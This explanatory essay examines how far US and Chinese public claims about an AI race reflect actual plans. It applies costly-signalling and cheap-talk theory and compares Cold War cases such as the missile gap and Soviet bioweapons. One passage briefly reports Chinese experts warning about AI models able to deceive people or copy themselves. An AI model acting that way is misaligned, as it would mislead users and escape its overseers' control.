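# US and Chinese statements about the AI race: how far they match actual plans

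## What counts as an AI race statement, and who is it for?

The United States and China build most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence, but their governments describe this very differently. The White House published its strategy, *Winning the race* (2025), on 23 July 2025. The government website that presents it, *AI Action Plan*, opens with the claim that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Three days later, China's premier, Li Qiang, opened an AI conference in Shanghai by calling for global consensus. He warned that without it, AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, as Sobhan (2025) reported in *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*. He also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025).

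Taken literally, the two statements mean that only one country is racing. Few people take them literally, but it is hard to know how to read them instead.

### The kinds of statement

A race statement is a public claim, by a government or a company, that AI development is or is not a contest between the United States and China. Donald Trump makes one when he says "We are leading China by a lot" in a clip that opens the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (June 2026). His remark that AI is bigger than the internet doesn't count, because it only praises the technology. American executives who mention "the race" may also mean the one among their own companies. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, described on the same podcast how US laboratories compete to reach the most capable systems first, a rivalry that would presumably continue without any Chinese competitors.

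The most common kind of AI race statement is a claim to be ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in another of the Brookings clips, called China second and "trailing substantially". Chinese state media claim that the gap is closing. Officials also warn about losing. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

Trump has combined a boast that the United States is ahead in AI with a warning about what is at stake. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. A day later Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). He gave the US lead as a reason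 not to slow down, but he could have argued for the same policy by saying the country was behind. When opposite claims about who is ahead support the same policy, neither is good evidence of what the speaker believes.

A denial of racing rejects the description itself, openly or by implication. Li's speech did so by implication, since he presented AI as something for all countries to share. His proposed organisation is an example of the last kind of statement, the offer to cooperate. Such offers can also be competitive. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, a set of comments by fellows of the Washington think tank, Kenton Thibaut described China's proposals as part of a long effort to win over developing countries and dominate AI governance. This is an outsider's interpretation, and the piece cites no Chinese document that confirms it, but it fits the setting because Li was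 addressing an international conference and many of the countries he hoped to attract had no part in the race. Trump cited the US lead when he rejected cooperation. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said on 26 September 2026, as reported in ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

### A race to what, and who is ahead

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability. Leading American laboratories name one or both as their goal, which gives their race an endpoint, though not a clear one. R. David Edelman, a former Obama administration official, said on the Brookings programme that nobody will get a memo when AGI arrives, and that one could argue some form of it already exists. Chan thinks most Chinese effort aims instead to spread AI through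 factories, hospitals and government offices. If he is right, the two countries have different goals, and "ahead" means something different in each.

The terminology became more confusing on 29 September 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that the order gives SI the meaning US law already gives AI. An American official who now promises leadership in super intelligence may therefore be referring to technology as ordinary as a chatbot.

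Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Outsiders often treat it as a measure of effort because it requires chips, electricity and money. Export controls are rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making tools to another country, and the United States applies them to China. Chan judges that they are slowing Chinese laboratories for now, while giving Beijing a strong incentive to build a chip industry that needs no American parts.

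In late 2026, American models are still months ahead of Chinese ones, though the size of the lead depends on who measures it and what they measure. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains its own index of model capabilities, had found an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

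Then, on 16 July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of front-end coding (the visible part of websites and apps). Axios overstated this result in its headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a test by two government institutes, found K3 significantly below the latest frontier models at cyber tasks, such as writing code to exploit software flaws. By September, Western experts generally put the American lead at around six months, according to *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026). At the end of November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the prospect of a Chinese lag of up to nine months.

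CAISI is part of the US government, which claims the lead, so its figures alone would warrant caution, but Epoch AI's index also shows the US ahead. These comparisons cover only models that companies have released, and the gap between the two countries' unreleased systems could be larger or smaller.

Even the reasons for China's progress are disputed. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their systems on American models, a practice known as distillation. Analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) did not think distillation was the only explanation and also cited efficiency. If distillation explains the progress, Washington can treat it as theft and punish it, whereas gains in efficiency would be an achievement that controls on chips may have encouraged.

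### One sentence, several audiences

In August 2026 Trump told leaders from technology, cryptocurrency and finance at the White House that the United States was "way ahead" of China. IANS's *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026) reports that he also looked forward to discussing AI with Xi Jinping, China's president, in September. He said he wanted no regulation that would stifle the industry, and that any mayor or governor should be glad of a data centre for the jobs and taxes.

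So a single claim about China reached at least four groups. Xi could hear a negotiator claiming a strong position. Investors in the room could hear that they had backed the winning side, legislators that rules would put the lead at risk, and voters that the building site near them was part of a national success. The claim had these effects whether or not Trump had considered each of them.

Investors are a more important audience for these statements than for most diplomacy, because private capital funds so much of the American effort. After Kimi K3 appeared, Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value (Fortune, 2026). An American executive who says the lead is safe is therefore also defending a share price. Industry can be both an audience for government statements and a source of public support for them. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's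 Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collected tributes to the strategy, including one from Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, who praised its mission to win the race.

Allies and undecided countries want to know whose technology and rules they will have to live with. The Atlantic Council's contributors thought the American plan served this audience badly. Thibaut noted that it treats partners largely as customers or obstacles, and Iria Puyosa expected developing countries to find it confrontational. Potential recruits are a smaller but valuable audience. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) cites figures showing that 28 percent of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 came from the United States and 26 percent from China. A laboratory or country that can present itself as the place where the important work happens has an advantage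 in recruiting them.

The political scientist Robert Putnam supplied the standard account of why leaders talk to several audiences at once. His 1988 article "Diplomacy and Domestic Politics" described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with a foreign counterpart while also seeking the consent they need at home from groups such as the legislature, party, ministries and industries. Putnam called the range of agreements those domestic groups would accept the leader's "win-set". A deal is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap.

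He also argued that a small win-set can help a negotiator. One who can plausibly say "my legislature would never accept that" may get a better deal, but also runs a higher risk of getting none. Race statements can shrink the win-set. A president who tells voters that any slowdown hands victory to China makes an agreement to slow down harder to sell at home, but also gives himself an excuse to use abroad. The model applies to Beijing too, because Xi needs a party and a bureaucracy to carry out what he signs, even though he faces no competitive election.

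Domestic politics cannot explain everything, though. In his speech to the United Nations on 22 September 2026, Trump dismissed warnings about AI and presented the race with China as one the United States must win. Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* that he kept to this position although advisers had warned that public distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the midterm elections. If the advisers were right, he was not simply telling voters what they wanted to hear, and may have been addressing another audience or saying what he believed.

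### Three meanings of private intent

Whether he meant it depends on private intent, which is what an actor plans or believes but does not publish. The term covers three things, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

A statement about the AI race can be compared with a hidden plan, meaning a decision already made but kept secret, such as a classified weapons programme or an unannounced model. It can also be compared with a private belief, such as whether Trump thinks the American lead is large, even if no plan depends on that belief. For a large organisation, the comparison can also be with the overall direction of its decisions. Chan mentioned estimates that American spending on data centres and computing would reach a trillion dollars or more in 2027. That sum is the total of what rival companies decided for their own reasons, and no official in Washington chose it, but an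 analyst in Beijing could reasonably treat it as the best available evidence of what America is trying to do. Decisions and resources are usually the best evidence for governments and companies, because no single person can say what the whole country or company really believes.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the American strategy had three official authors: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who was acting as national security adviser. Officials with such different jobs can all use the word "race" and want different things from it. The political scientist Graham Allison argued in *Essence of Decision*, his 1971 book on the Cuban missile crisis, that what looks from outside like a government's choice is often the product of bargaining among officials and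 of routines that nobody reconsidered.

Edelman made a similar point about Washington, calling the race "a rationalization of policy" that officials have chosen for other reasons, though he said some people on both sides believe in it completely. He thought the idea was more deeply built into policy in China. This is one experienced insider's judgement, and he served under a different president.

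Opinion in China is also divided. Wasil and Durgin gathered public statements on extreme AI risks from both countries. In China, they found a national standards committee telling companies to be wary of models able to deceive people or copy themselves, and Peking University computer scientists writing that an "intelligence explosion", a runaway growth in AI ability, would by default end in catastrophe. These don't sound like statements from a country set on winning an AI race. But Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged such dangers, so their collection shows that people at respected institutions have this worry, but not how common it is. They also point out that public sources don't reveal what policymakers tell one another in private.

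### How words and plans come apart

A statement can differ from a plan without being a lie. In *Why Leaders Lie* (2011), the political scientist John Mearsheimer distinguished three kinds of deception. Lying is saying something you know or suspect to be false in the hope that others will believe it. Spinning is arranging true facts to your advantage and playing down the rest. Concealment is withholding information that would damage your case. Mearsheimer concluded that leaders lie to other governments less often than people suppose, and are more willing to lie to their own publics.

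In May 1960 the United States said that a U-2 spy plane lost over the Soviet Union had been studying the weather, which was a lie in his sense. The wartime secrecy around the atomic bomb was mostly concealment. Spin, or selective emphasis, is routine in statements about the AI race. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. American officials prefer to measure the gap in months. Each side has picked the unit that makes it look better, but both measures can be accurate, because a small difference in test scores may take many months to close.

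Bluffing is like lying, but it concerns what the speaker would do rather than the facts. In October 1969 Richard Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert to make Soviet leaders think he might escalate the war in Vietnam, though he had no firm plan to do so.

Speakers can avoid being held to a claim by making it deliberately vague. "By a lot" could mean a lead of four months or 14, and no test result can refute it. Li complained about "a few countries" without naming the United States, so Beijing could deny having attacked anyone even though Washington could recognise itself in the complaint.

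The remaining mismatches are honest mistakes. Fortune reported that Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at least six months before many observers, including Amodei, had expected a Chinese laboratory to do so. Anyone who had called the American lead comfortable that spring was sincere but wrong.

Governments also change their minds, so a conflict between two official positions doesn't necessarily mean that the first was a pretence. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, which in practice stopped the sales. By July the administration had reversed its position and was promising to grant the licences.

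## When does a statement tell a rival anything about a state's plans?

Officials in Washington and Beijing know that the other side may lie, bluff or change its mind, so they discount what they hear. A rival therefore learns something from a statement about the AI race only if the speaker would have been less likely to make it if it were false. Political scientists and economists have worked out when that condition holds, but they have mostly used wars and territorial disputes as examples, so some of their results apply to AI better than others.

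### Why rivals cannot simply ask each other

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why countries fight. War costs lives and money, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides would prefer. Fearon illustrated this with two states bargaining over $100, where a war would cost each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning the whole sum, fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is sure it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both that much.

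Two rational governments can hold such incompatible beliefs when each has private information, such as how good its forces are or how much it would endure to win. Both could gain by sharing what they know, but each also wants the best deal it can get, so it has reasons to misrepresent its position. It may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it to keep the advantage of surprise.

Fearon then let one state in his model announce how hard it would fight. If the rival believed the announcement and demanded less from a state that sounded determined, every state would sound determined, whether or not it was. The rival would realise this, so it would learn nothing from the announcement and make the same demand whatever it heard.

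On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but Russia would have said the same thing if it had been bluffing. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russia's warnings did little to change minds in Berlin.

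Fearon's example of concealment is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance. Japan had better intelligence and a plan of attack, but it could not correct the Russian estimate without explaining how it meant to win. A government or laboratory with an unpublished AI training method has the same difficulty, because proving that it has the method may mean revealing it.

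Honest statements would not remove every cause of war. Fearon's other explanation for war is that states may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, even when they understand each other's aims perfectly. A country that truthfully says it has no plan to build superintelligence can still adopt one next year. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to superintelligence and treats this commitment problem as the more dangerous.

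### When cheap talk is worth listening to

The announcement in Fearon's model is cheap talk, meaning a message that the sender loses nothing by sending, even if it proves false. The economists Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that cheap talk can still carry information when the interests of sender and listener partly coincide, and that it carries more when those interests are closer. Even then, the sender reports only the range in which the truth lies.

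Suppose a government knows how far ahead its AI companies are, and the true lead is equally likely to be anything from zero to 12 months. It wants an ally to act as if the lead were one month longer than it is. The ally can't trust an exact figure, because the government would exaggerate it. But in the standard version of the model, the government can honestly choose between two messages, "less than four months" and "more than four months". The ally then assumes the middle of the range, which is two months or eight. If the lead is three months, the government wants the ally to assume four, which is closer to two than to eight, so it has no reason to exaggerate. If the lead is five months, it wants the ally to assume six, which is closer to eight, so it sends the larger message. But if it wanted to inflate the lead by three months or more, it would always send the larger message, and the ally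 would learn nothing.

A state may therefore be vague because it is being evasive, or because even a friendly listener might not believe a more precise claim.

The United States and China want each other to believe very different things about who is ahead and what they intend, so a statement on those subjects with no action or commitment behind it should tell a rival little. Such a statement is more likely to be informative when it concerns a danger to both countries, such as a terrorist group using AI to design a pathogen. Even then, the rival may suspect that the warning is an attempt to slow its own AI development.

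Public statements can be more informative because they have several audiences. *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) extended Crawford and Sobel's model to two listeners and found that a sender may be able to say something believable in public that neither listener would believe in private. An American AI company, for example, might want investors to think its lead over China is large and Congress to think it is small. It would shade the truth with either one in private, but in public each exaggeration would hurt it with the other audience. This helps only where the sender wants different audiences to believe different things. Trump's "way ahead" boast in August 2026 served him with all of his audiences, so none gave him a reason to understate the lead.

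A rival can also judge a state's plans by evidence other than its statements. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal's meaning depends on a shared understanding, and a dishonest state can send one as easily as an honest state can. An index is evidence about plans that is hard to fake and wasn't produced to persuade anyone. A speech about peaceful AI is a signal, while the electricity flowing into a data centre is an index, because the computers can't run without it. Jervis warned that indices can lose their value once a state learns that others are watching them, since it then has a reason to manipulate them.

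### What makes a signal convincing

A state that wants its rival to believe it can choose a signal that an insincere state would find too expensive. Such a signal separates the two types when the sincere sender's cost is no more than its gain from being believed, and the insincere sender's cost exceeds its gain. If C is the cost and B the benefit of being believed, the condition is:

C(sincere) ≤ B(sincere) and C(insincere) > B(insincere)

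In a hypothetical case, a government can invite foreign inspectors into its data centres to show a rival that it has no secret superintelligence project. If the rival is convinced, it will relax export controls, which is worth $20 billion to the government. The visit would cost a sincere government $5 billion in exposed commercial secrets. It would cost a government hiding a project $50 billion, because the project would end, so only the sincere government would send the invitation.

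If the commercial secrets were worth $30 billion, the sincere government would refuse too, and the rival would learn nothing from a refusal. The rival would also learn nothing if the inspectors could see so little that a visit cost either kind of government $5 billion, because both would accept.

Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a signal's credibility depends on what a dishonest sender would lose by sending it, and that an honest sender need not lose anything. Expense alone therefore proves little, since a government that is secretly racing can also afford a lavish international summit on AI safety.

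*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways to impose such costs. Leaders can tie their hands by making a public commitment that will hurt them politically if they break it, or they can sink costs by spending money now, for example on moving troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this brings a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledges that real leaders sometimes bluff, which his model doesn't explain.

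Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these methods differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. The sender bears sunk costs immediately, whatever it does later. With tied hands, it bears a cost only in the future, and only if it breaks its word. Combining the two properties gives four mechanisms, and Quek named the two missing ones. Reducible costs fall on the sender immediately, but it can recover them by doing what it said. Instalment costs fall on the sender in the future, whatever it does.

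Quek tested all four with 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and was told how much the threat cost X on a scale from 0 to 10. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The scores come from this territorial scenario, and the AI examples in the table are illustrations.

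| Mechanism | AI example | Average score when the cost was 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | A state that says it isn't racing scraps a large stock of advanced chips | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Reducible costs | A state that threatens to out-build its rival buys chips and power plants in advance | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |
| Tied hands | A president promises in public not to build superintelligence without safeguards, and voters would punish a breach | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
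| Instalment costs | A state binds itself to pay for a foreign inspection office for 20 years | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |

Small costs added no credibility unless the sender could recover them. The low scores for low-cost signals fit Fearon's suspicion that a half-hearted signal reveals a lack of resolve, since a determined state would have sent a stronger one. Instalment costs did worst, and even high ones were not clearly more convincing than a free threat, perhaps because people discount future payments or doubt that the sender will keep paying. However, 54 percent of the people who read about a free threat in the sunk-cost experiment found it credible, so cheap talk influences people more than the theory suggests.

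The participants were members of the public judging imaginary countries, and none judged a promise of restraint. Quek cites another study in which a highly elite group responded to costly signals much as a national sample did, which makes the results somewhat more relevant to governments.

Reducible costs also help explain why some inexpensive gestures have worked. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, John F. Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the Guantanamo base. Soviet military intelligence then reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Both steps would have reduced the harm of a war to a government that meant to fight one, though neither would have helped it win a battle. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, received the hospital report just before he wrote to Kennedy proposing a settlement. Other alarming intelligence arrived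 at the same time, so nobody can say how much the hospital report mattered.

The same reasoning applies to AI investment. If a government buys power plants and chips before threatening to out-build its rival, it gets their full value only by carrying out the threat. But a government that is bluffing can rent out its data centres to ordinary customers. If it can recover most of the cost this way, the purchase is weaker evidence of what it intends.

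### How far a signal should change a rival's mind

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in an observer's belief. The observer starts with a prior, the probability they assign to a claim before seeing the new evidence, and then estimates how much more likely that evidence would be if the claim were false than if it were true.

Take an analyst who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a foreign state is secretly racing to build superintelligence. The state announces, "We are not racing." Suppose 90 percent of racing states would say this, and 95 percent of states that were not racing. All the numbers here are illustrative. The new probability is:

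(0.50 × 0.90) ÷ (0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.95) ≈ 0.49

The denial has lowered the analyst's estimate by about one percentage point. Now suppose the state allows inspectors into its largest data centres, something only 5 percent of racers would accept, compared with 60 percent of non-racers:

(0.50 × 0.05) ÷ (0.50 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.60) ≈ 0.08

The estimate falls to about 8 percent. It doesn't reach zero, because a few racers might think they could hide the project elsewhere.

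A refusal would raise the estimate to about 70 percent. That is well short of proof, because 40 percent of the innocent states in this example also refuse, perhaps to protect military or commercial secrets. Economists have studied the simpler case in which a sender can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes this and cheap talk as the two main approaches to communication. A state's silence is more suspicious when it could easily prove its innocence than when the proof would expose unrelated secrets.

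The analyst's initial estimate also matters. An analyst who began at 80 percent would still be at 79 percent after the denial, but at 25 percent after the state accepted the inspection. Two careful analysts with different initial estimates can therefore see a state accept the same inspection and disagree about whether it is safe to relax.

### Why reassurance is harder than threat

A state that says "We are not racing" is trying to reassure its rival that its aims are limited, whereas a threat is meant to make the rival back down. Yoder argues that reassurance is generally harder to make believable than a threat, partly because of the burden it places on an honest sender.

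A state can back up a threat by buying weapons, which also strengthen it if a fight comes. To reassure a rival, it must usually weaken itself by disarming or by opening its facilities to the other side, and even a peaceful government may decide that this is too dangerous. Holding back from advanced AI would give up whatever protection the technology offers, including protection against third countries. If honest states refuse to send strong signals of reassurance, dishonest states can send the same weak ones, and the rival can't tell them apart.

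A rising state has an additional reason to mislead. If it reveals hostile aims while it is weak, stronger states may stop its rise, but if it cooperates for a few years, it can pursue those aims later from a stronger position. Peaceful and hostile rising states therefore behave alike at first, so an observer can learn little about a state's aims from its good behaviour. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s, which largely accepted American-led rules. Some American observers noted that a hostile China would have done the same to avoid containment while its economy grew.

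The effect is the opposite for threats. A rising state that is bluffing does better to back down and wait, so one that stands firm while still weak is probably not bluffing. It will also be more willing to fight as it grows stronger.

It is unclear which country is rising in AI. China's models trail American ones, so China would fit Yoder's description of a rising state if it expected to close the gap. But if American companies expect to build superintelligence first and pull far ahead, the United States also fits the description, and Beijing has grounds to doubt American promises about how the United States would use that power.

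Observers must also work out which goals a state's behaviour serves. China's claims in the South China Sea might reflect a wish for natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping or national prestige. Only some of these goals threaten important American interests, and a state with hostile aims would claim to be pursuing a harmless one. The purpose of an AI data centre is at least as ambiguous, because the same building can serve hospitals or help an army choose targets, and its owner would have good reason to emphasise the hospitals.

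Yoder concludes that reassurance faces obstacles that threats do not, but not that it is impossible. He argues mostly from theory and from the kinds of signals that other scholars have identified. He says that how often each kind occurs is an empirical question.

### Do leaders pay for breaking their word?

Leaders could commit themselves just by speaking if breaking a public promise would hurt them. An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers at home for breaking a public commitment. In a 1994 article, Fearon argued that such costs were crucial to international crises. A leader who threatens force in public and then backs down looks weak or incompetent to the people who can remove them. An adversary who knows this should take the threat seriously. Democracies should have an advantage, because their leaders have more to fear from voters. But public threats can also lock two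 countries into a war that neither would otherwise have chosen.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders almost always left themselves room to retreat, for instance by warning of "grave consequences" without saying what they would be. Voters cared more about whether a policy worked than whether it matched an earlier speech, and they cared about national honour whether or not anyone had made a threat. Authoritarian governments did not seem to reason about democratic voters in the way Fearon's theory requires. In the few cases where audience costs mattered at all, the public was already hawkish, so it was hard to tell whether a leader feared punishment for breaking his word or for being soft.

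Sensible leaders are less likely to make an empty threat when they expect a heavy punishment for it, so the historical record rarely includes the cases that would show the largest punishments. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* makes this point about research using real-world cases. Snyder and Borghard's finding that leaders avoid firm commitments is harder to dismiss. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, reached the same conclusion from Cold War crises and argues that governments avoid binding themselves because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. A government unsure what its rival's laboratories are doing would have a similar reason to keep open the option of speeding up its own AI development.

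Survey experiments avoid the problem of missing cases because researchers can invent an empty threat and show it to a random group of people. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two such experiments in China, on territorial and maritime disputes. One used a hypothetical scenario, and the other reminded respondents of selected recent events. The researchers varied what the government had said and measured approval of its performance. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when it followed an explicit threat to use force, which suggests that even an unelected government can lose public approval by bluffing. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that came to nothing. Approval also rose when the government justified current restraint by pointing to future success, or recalled past injustices by foreign powers.

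Li and Chen (2018) surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults in another series of experiments. Respondents expressed substantial disapproval of empty threats and commitments, and worried about damage to China's international reputation. Together, the two studies make it hard to argue that audience costs exist only in democracies. They don't show that disapproval in a survey would change what the Chinese government does, or that the US government would take it into account.

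The Chinese government has other ways to make public opinion visible abroad. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argued that the government sends a signal when it allows or suppresses anti-foreign protests, because they are risky to permit and politically damaging to stop. Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, gives public opinion a wider role, arguing that vivid displays of anger draw foreign attention to a threat and that the state's visible control over them shows it can still call the threat off. Mass protests over training compute seem unlikely, so this kind of signal seems more useful in a dispute about Taiwan than in one about AI models.

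Most statements about the AI race, such as "We are leading China by a lot," don't commit a leader to anything an audience could check. If Chinese respondents' approval of bluster extends to AI, tough talk about the race may benefit the speaker at home, which would make it weaker evidence of a plan.

Promises of restraint are more specific, but audience costs seem to be weakest for them. Yoder reviews experiments in which broken assurances led to smaller audience costs than broken threats, or to none. Two studies that had found such costs for assurances failed to replicate. The usual explanation is that voters are hawkish and forgive a leader who turns out to be tougher than promised. AI could be an exception. If public distrust of the technology is as strong as Trump's advisers feared, voters might punish a president who promised to slow down and then didn't. None of these experiments tested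 this.

### What leaders can say in private

Governments constantly rely on secret diplomacy, which would be nearly useless if audience costs were the main source of credibility. Shuhei Kurizaki offered an explanation in his 2007 article "Efficient Secrecy". In his model, both leaders have domestic audiences. A public threat is more credible than a private one, but it is also harder for the other leader to give in to, because they would have to retreat in front of their own public. Kurizaki showed that these two effects can balance, so that a private threat works as well as a public one.

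Yoder notes that a leader who negotiates secretly with a rival also risks being found out by a hawkish public at home. The leader runs that risk whether or not they intend to keep the bargain, so it is something like an instalment cost.

Robert Trager's *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, first published in 2011, shows how private talk can be informative even without such risks, as long as the two sides are bargaining over more than one issue. In his model, a state that says it cares more about one issue is believable because saying so weakens its chance of getting its way on the other. In the 1960s, for example, American officials acknowledged that they would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made their determination to hold Berlin more credible. Trager's work builds on earlier results in economics, including Marco Battaglini's finding that a listener may be able to learn the whole truth when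 several issues are under discussion and more than one expert speaks.

A Chinese negotiator might similarly tell an American one that access to advanced chips matters more to Beijing than the wording of an AI safety agreement. Saying so would weaken his bargaining position on the wording, which would give the American reason to believe him about the chips. But this would give him no reason to reveal a secret project to build superintelligence. Trager's result applies when both sides already know they disagree and want to show what matters most to them, so it doesn't cover a state that hides its priorities to appear harmless.

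Private exchanges may therefore be better at revealing priorities than at proving peaceful intentions. Declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63 suggest that private Soviet statements influenced the White House more than public ones, which is some reason to take private exchanges seriously. But outsiders usually wait decades for such records. In the meantime, the lack of a public assurance doesn't show that nobody gave one in private.

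## How have rivals' real plans been told apart from their public claims?

Historians can now use archives, defectors' accounts and later admissions to compare some Soviet claims about weapons with what the Soviet Union was building. Two cases are especially useful for judging statements about AI. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders boasted of a missile force they didn't have, and from the 1970s they denied having a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

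### A boast that Washington believed

In August 1957 the Soviet Union truthfully announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Khrushchev went further on 5 February 1959, when he said that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". He said he was describing the situation, not threatening anyone.

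American officials had few ways to check Soviet claims about missiles. The Soviet Union closed most of its territory to foreigners, and for most of the 1950s Western intelligence had no well-placed source in the missile programme. According to a CIA history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, CIA analysts accepted as fact in June 1959 that mass production had begun. In February 1960 the US intelligence agencies jointly forecast how many ICBM launchers the Soviet Union would have. The Air Force dissented, expecting more from 1962 onwards.

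| Date | Launchers actually in place | Joint US forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in missiles by 1961, and probably by 1959, even though Americans used the term "missile gap" for a supposed Soviet lead.

Khrushchev's words were only part of the reason for the mistake. The analysts' best evidence was the Soviet Union's continued testing of its first ICBM, which they assumed it meant to deploy. They didn't know that Soviet leaders had decided, probably around 1958, to field only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a better model. Some Americans also stood to gain from a high estimate. Later in 1960 the Air Force forecast about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy, which competed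 with it for money, expected about 50.

Some evidence already suggested that the Soviet Union was not building missiles on a large scale. In November 1958 a panel of outside experts expected 20 to 30 more Soviet missile tests by the following July. When it met again in August 1959 it counted only 15, and it concluded that the programme was not a crash effort. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, and nobody could find signs of activity on that scale. The Air Force replied that American reconnaissance was missing it.

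The Air Force's reply was hard to refute because only photographs of nearly every possible launch site could prove that there was no deployed force, while a single photograph could prove that there was one. The U-2 spy planes covered too little of the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower grounded them for 16 months at the height of the controversy. In August 1960, the first fully successful satellite in the Corona programme returned more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The following spring, Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and had very few working ICBMs.

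In September 1961, a US memo published by the State Department still described estimates ranging from "a few" Soviet ICBM launchers to 125. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), also published by the State Department, records that US intelligence agencies agreed on 10 to 25 later that month. They believed they now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. The Air Force dissented again, insisting that about 50 launchers were already in place. The agencies' new forecast of 75 to 125 launchers in mid-1963 turned out to be right. By 1963, American analysts had concluded that the Soviet Union had deployed its first type of ICBM on just four launchers at one complex, according to another estimate published by the State Department.

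The September 1961 estimate also confirmed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe. Anyone who decided that Khrushchev was bluffing about all his missiles would have overlooked the force that threatened America's allies.

### A denial that hid a weapons programme

The Soviet Union was among the first countries to sign the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. Within about two years, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines while secretly expanding the weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that the programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak.

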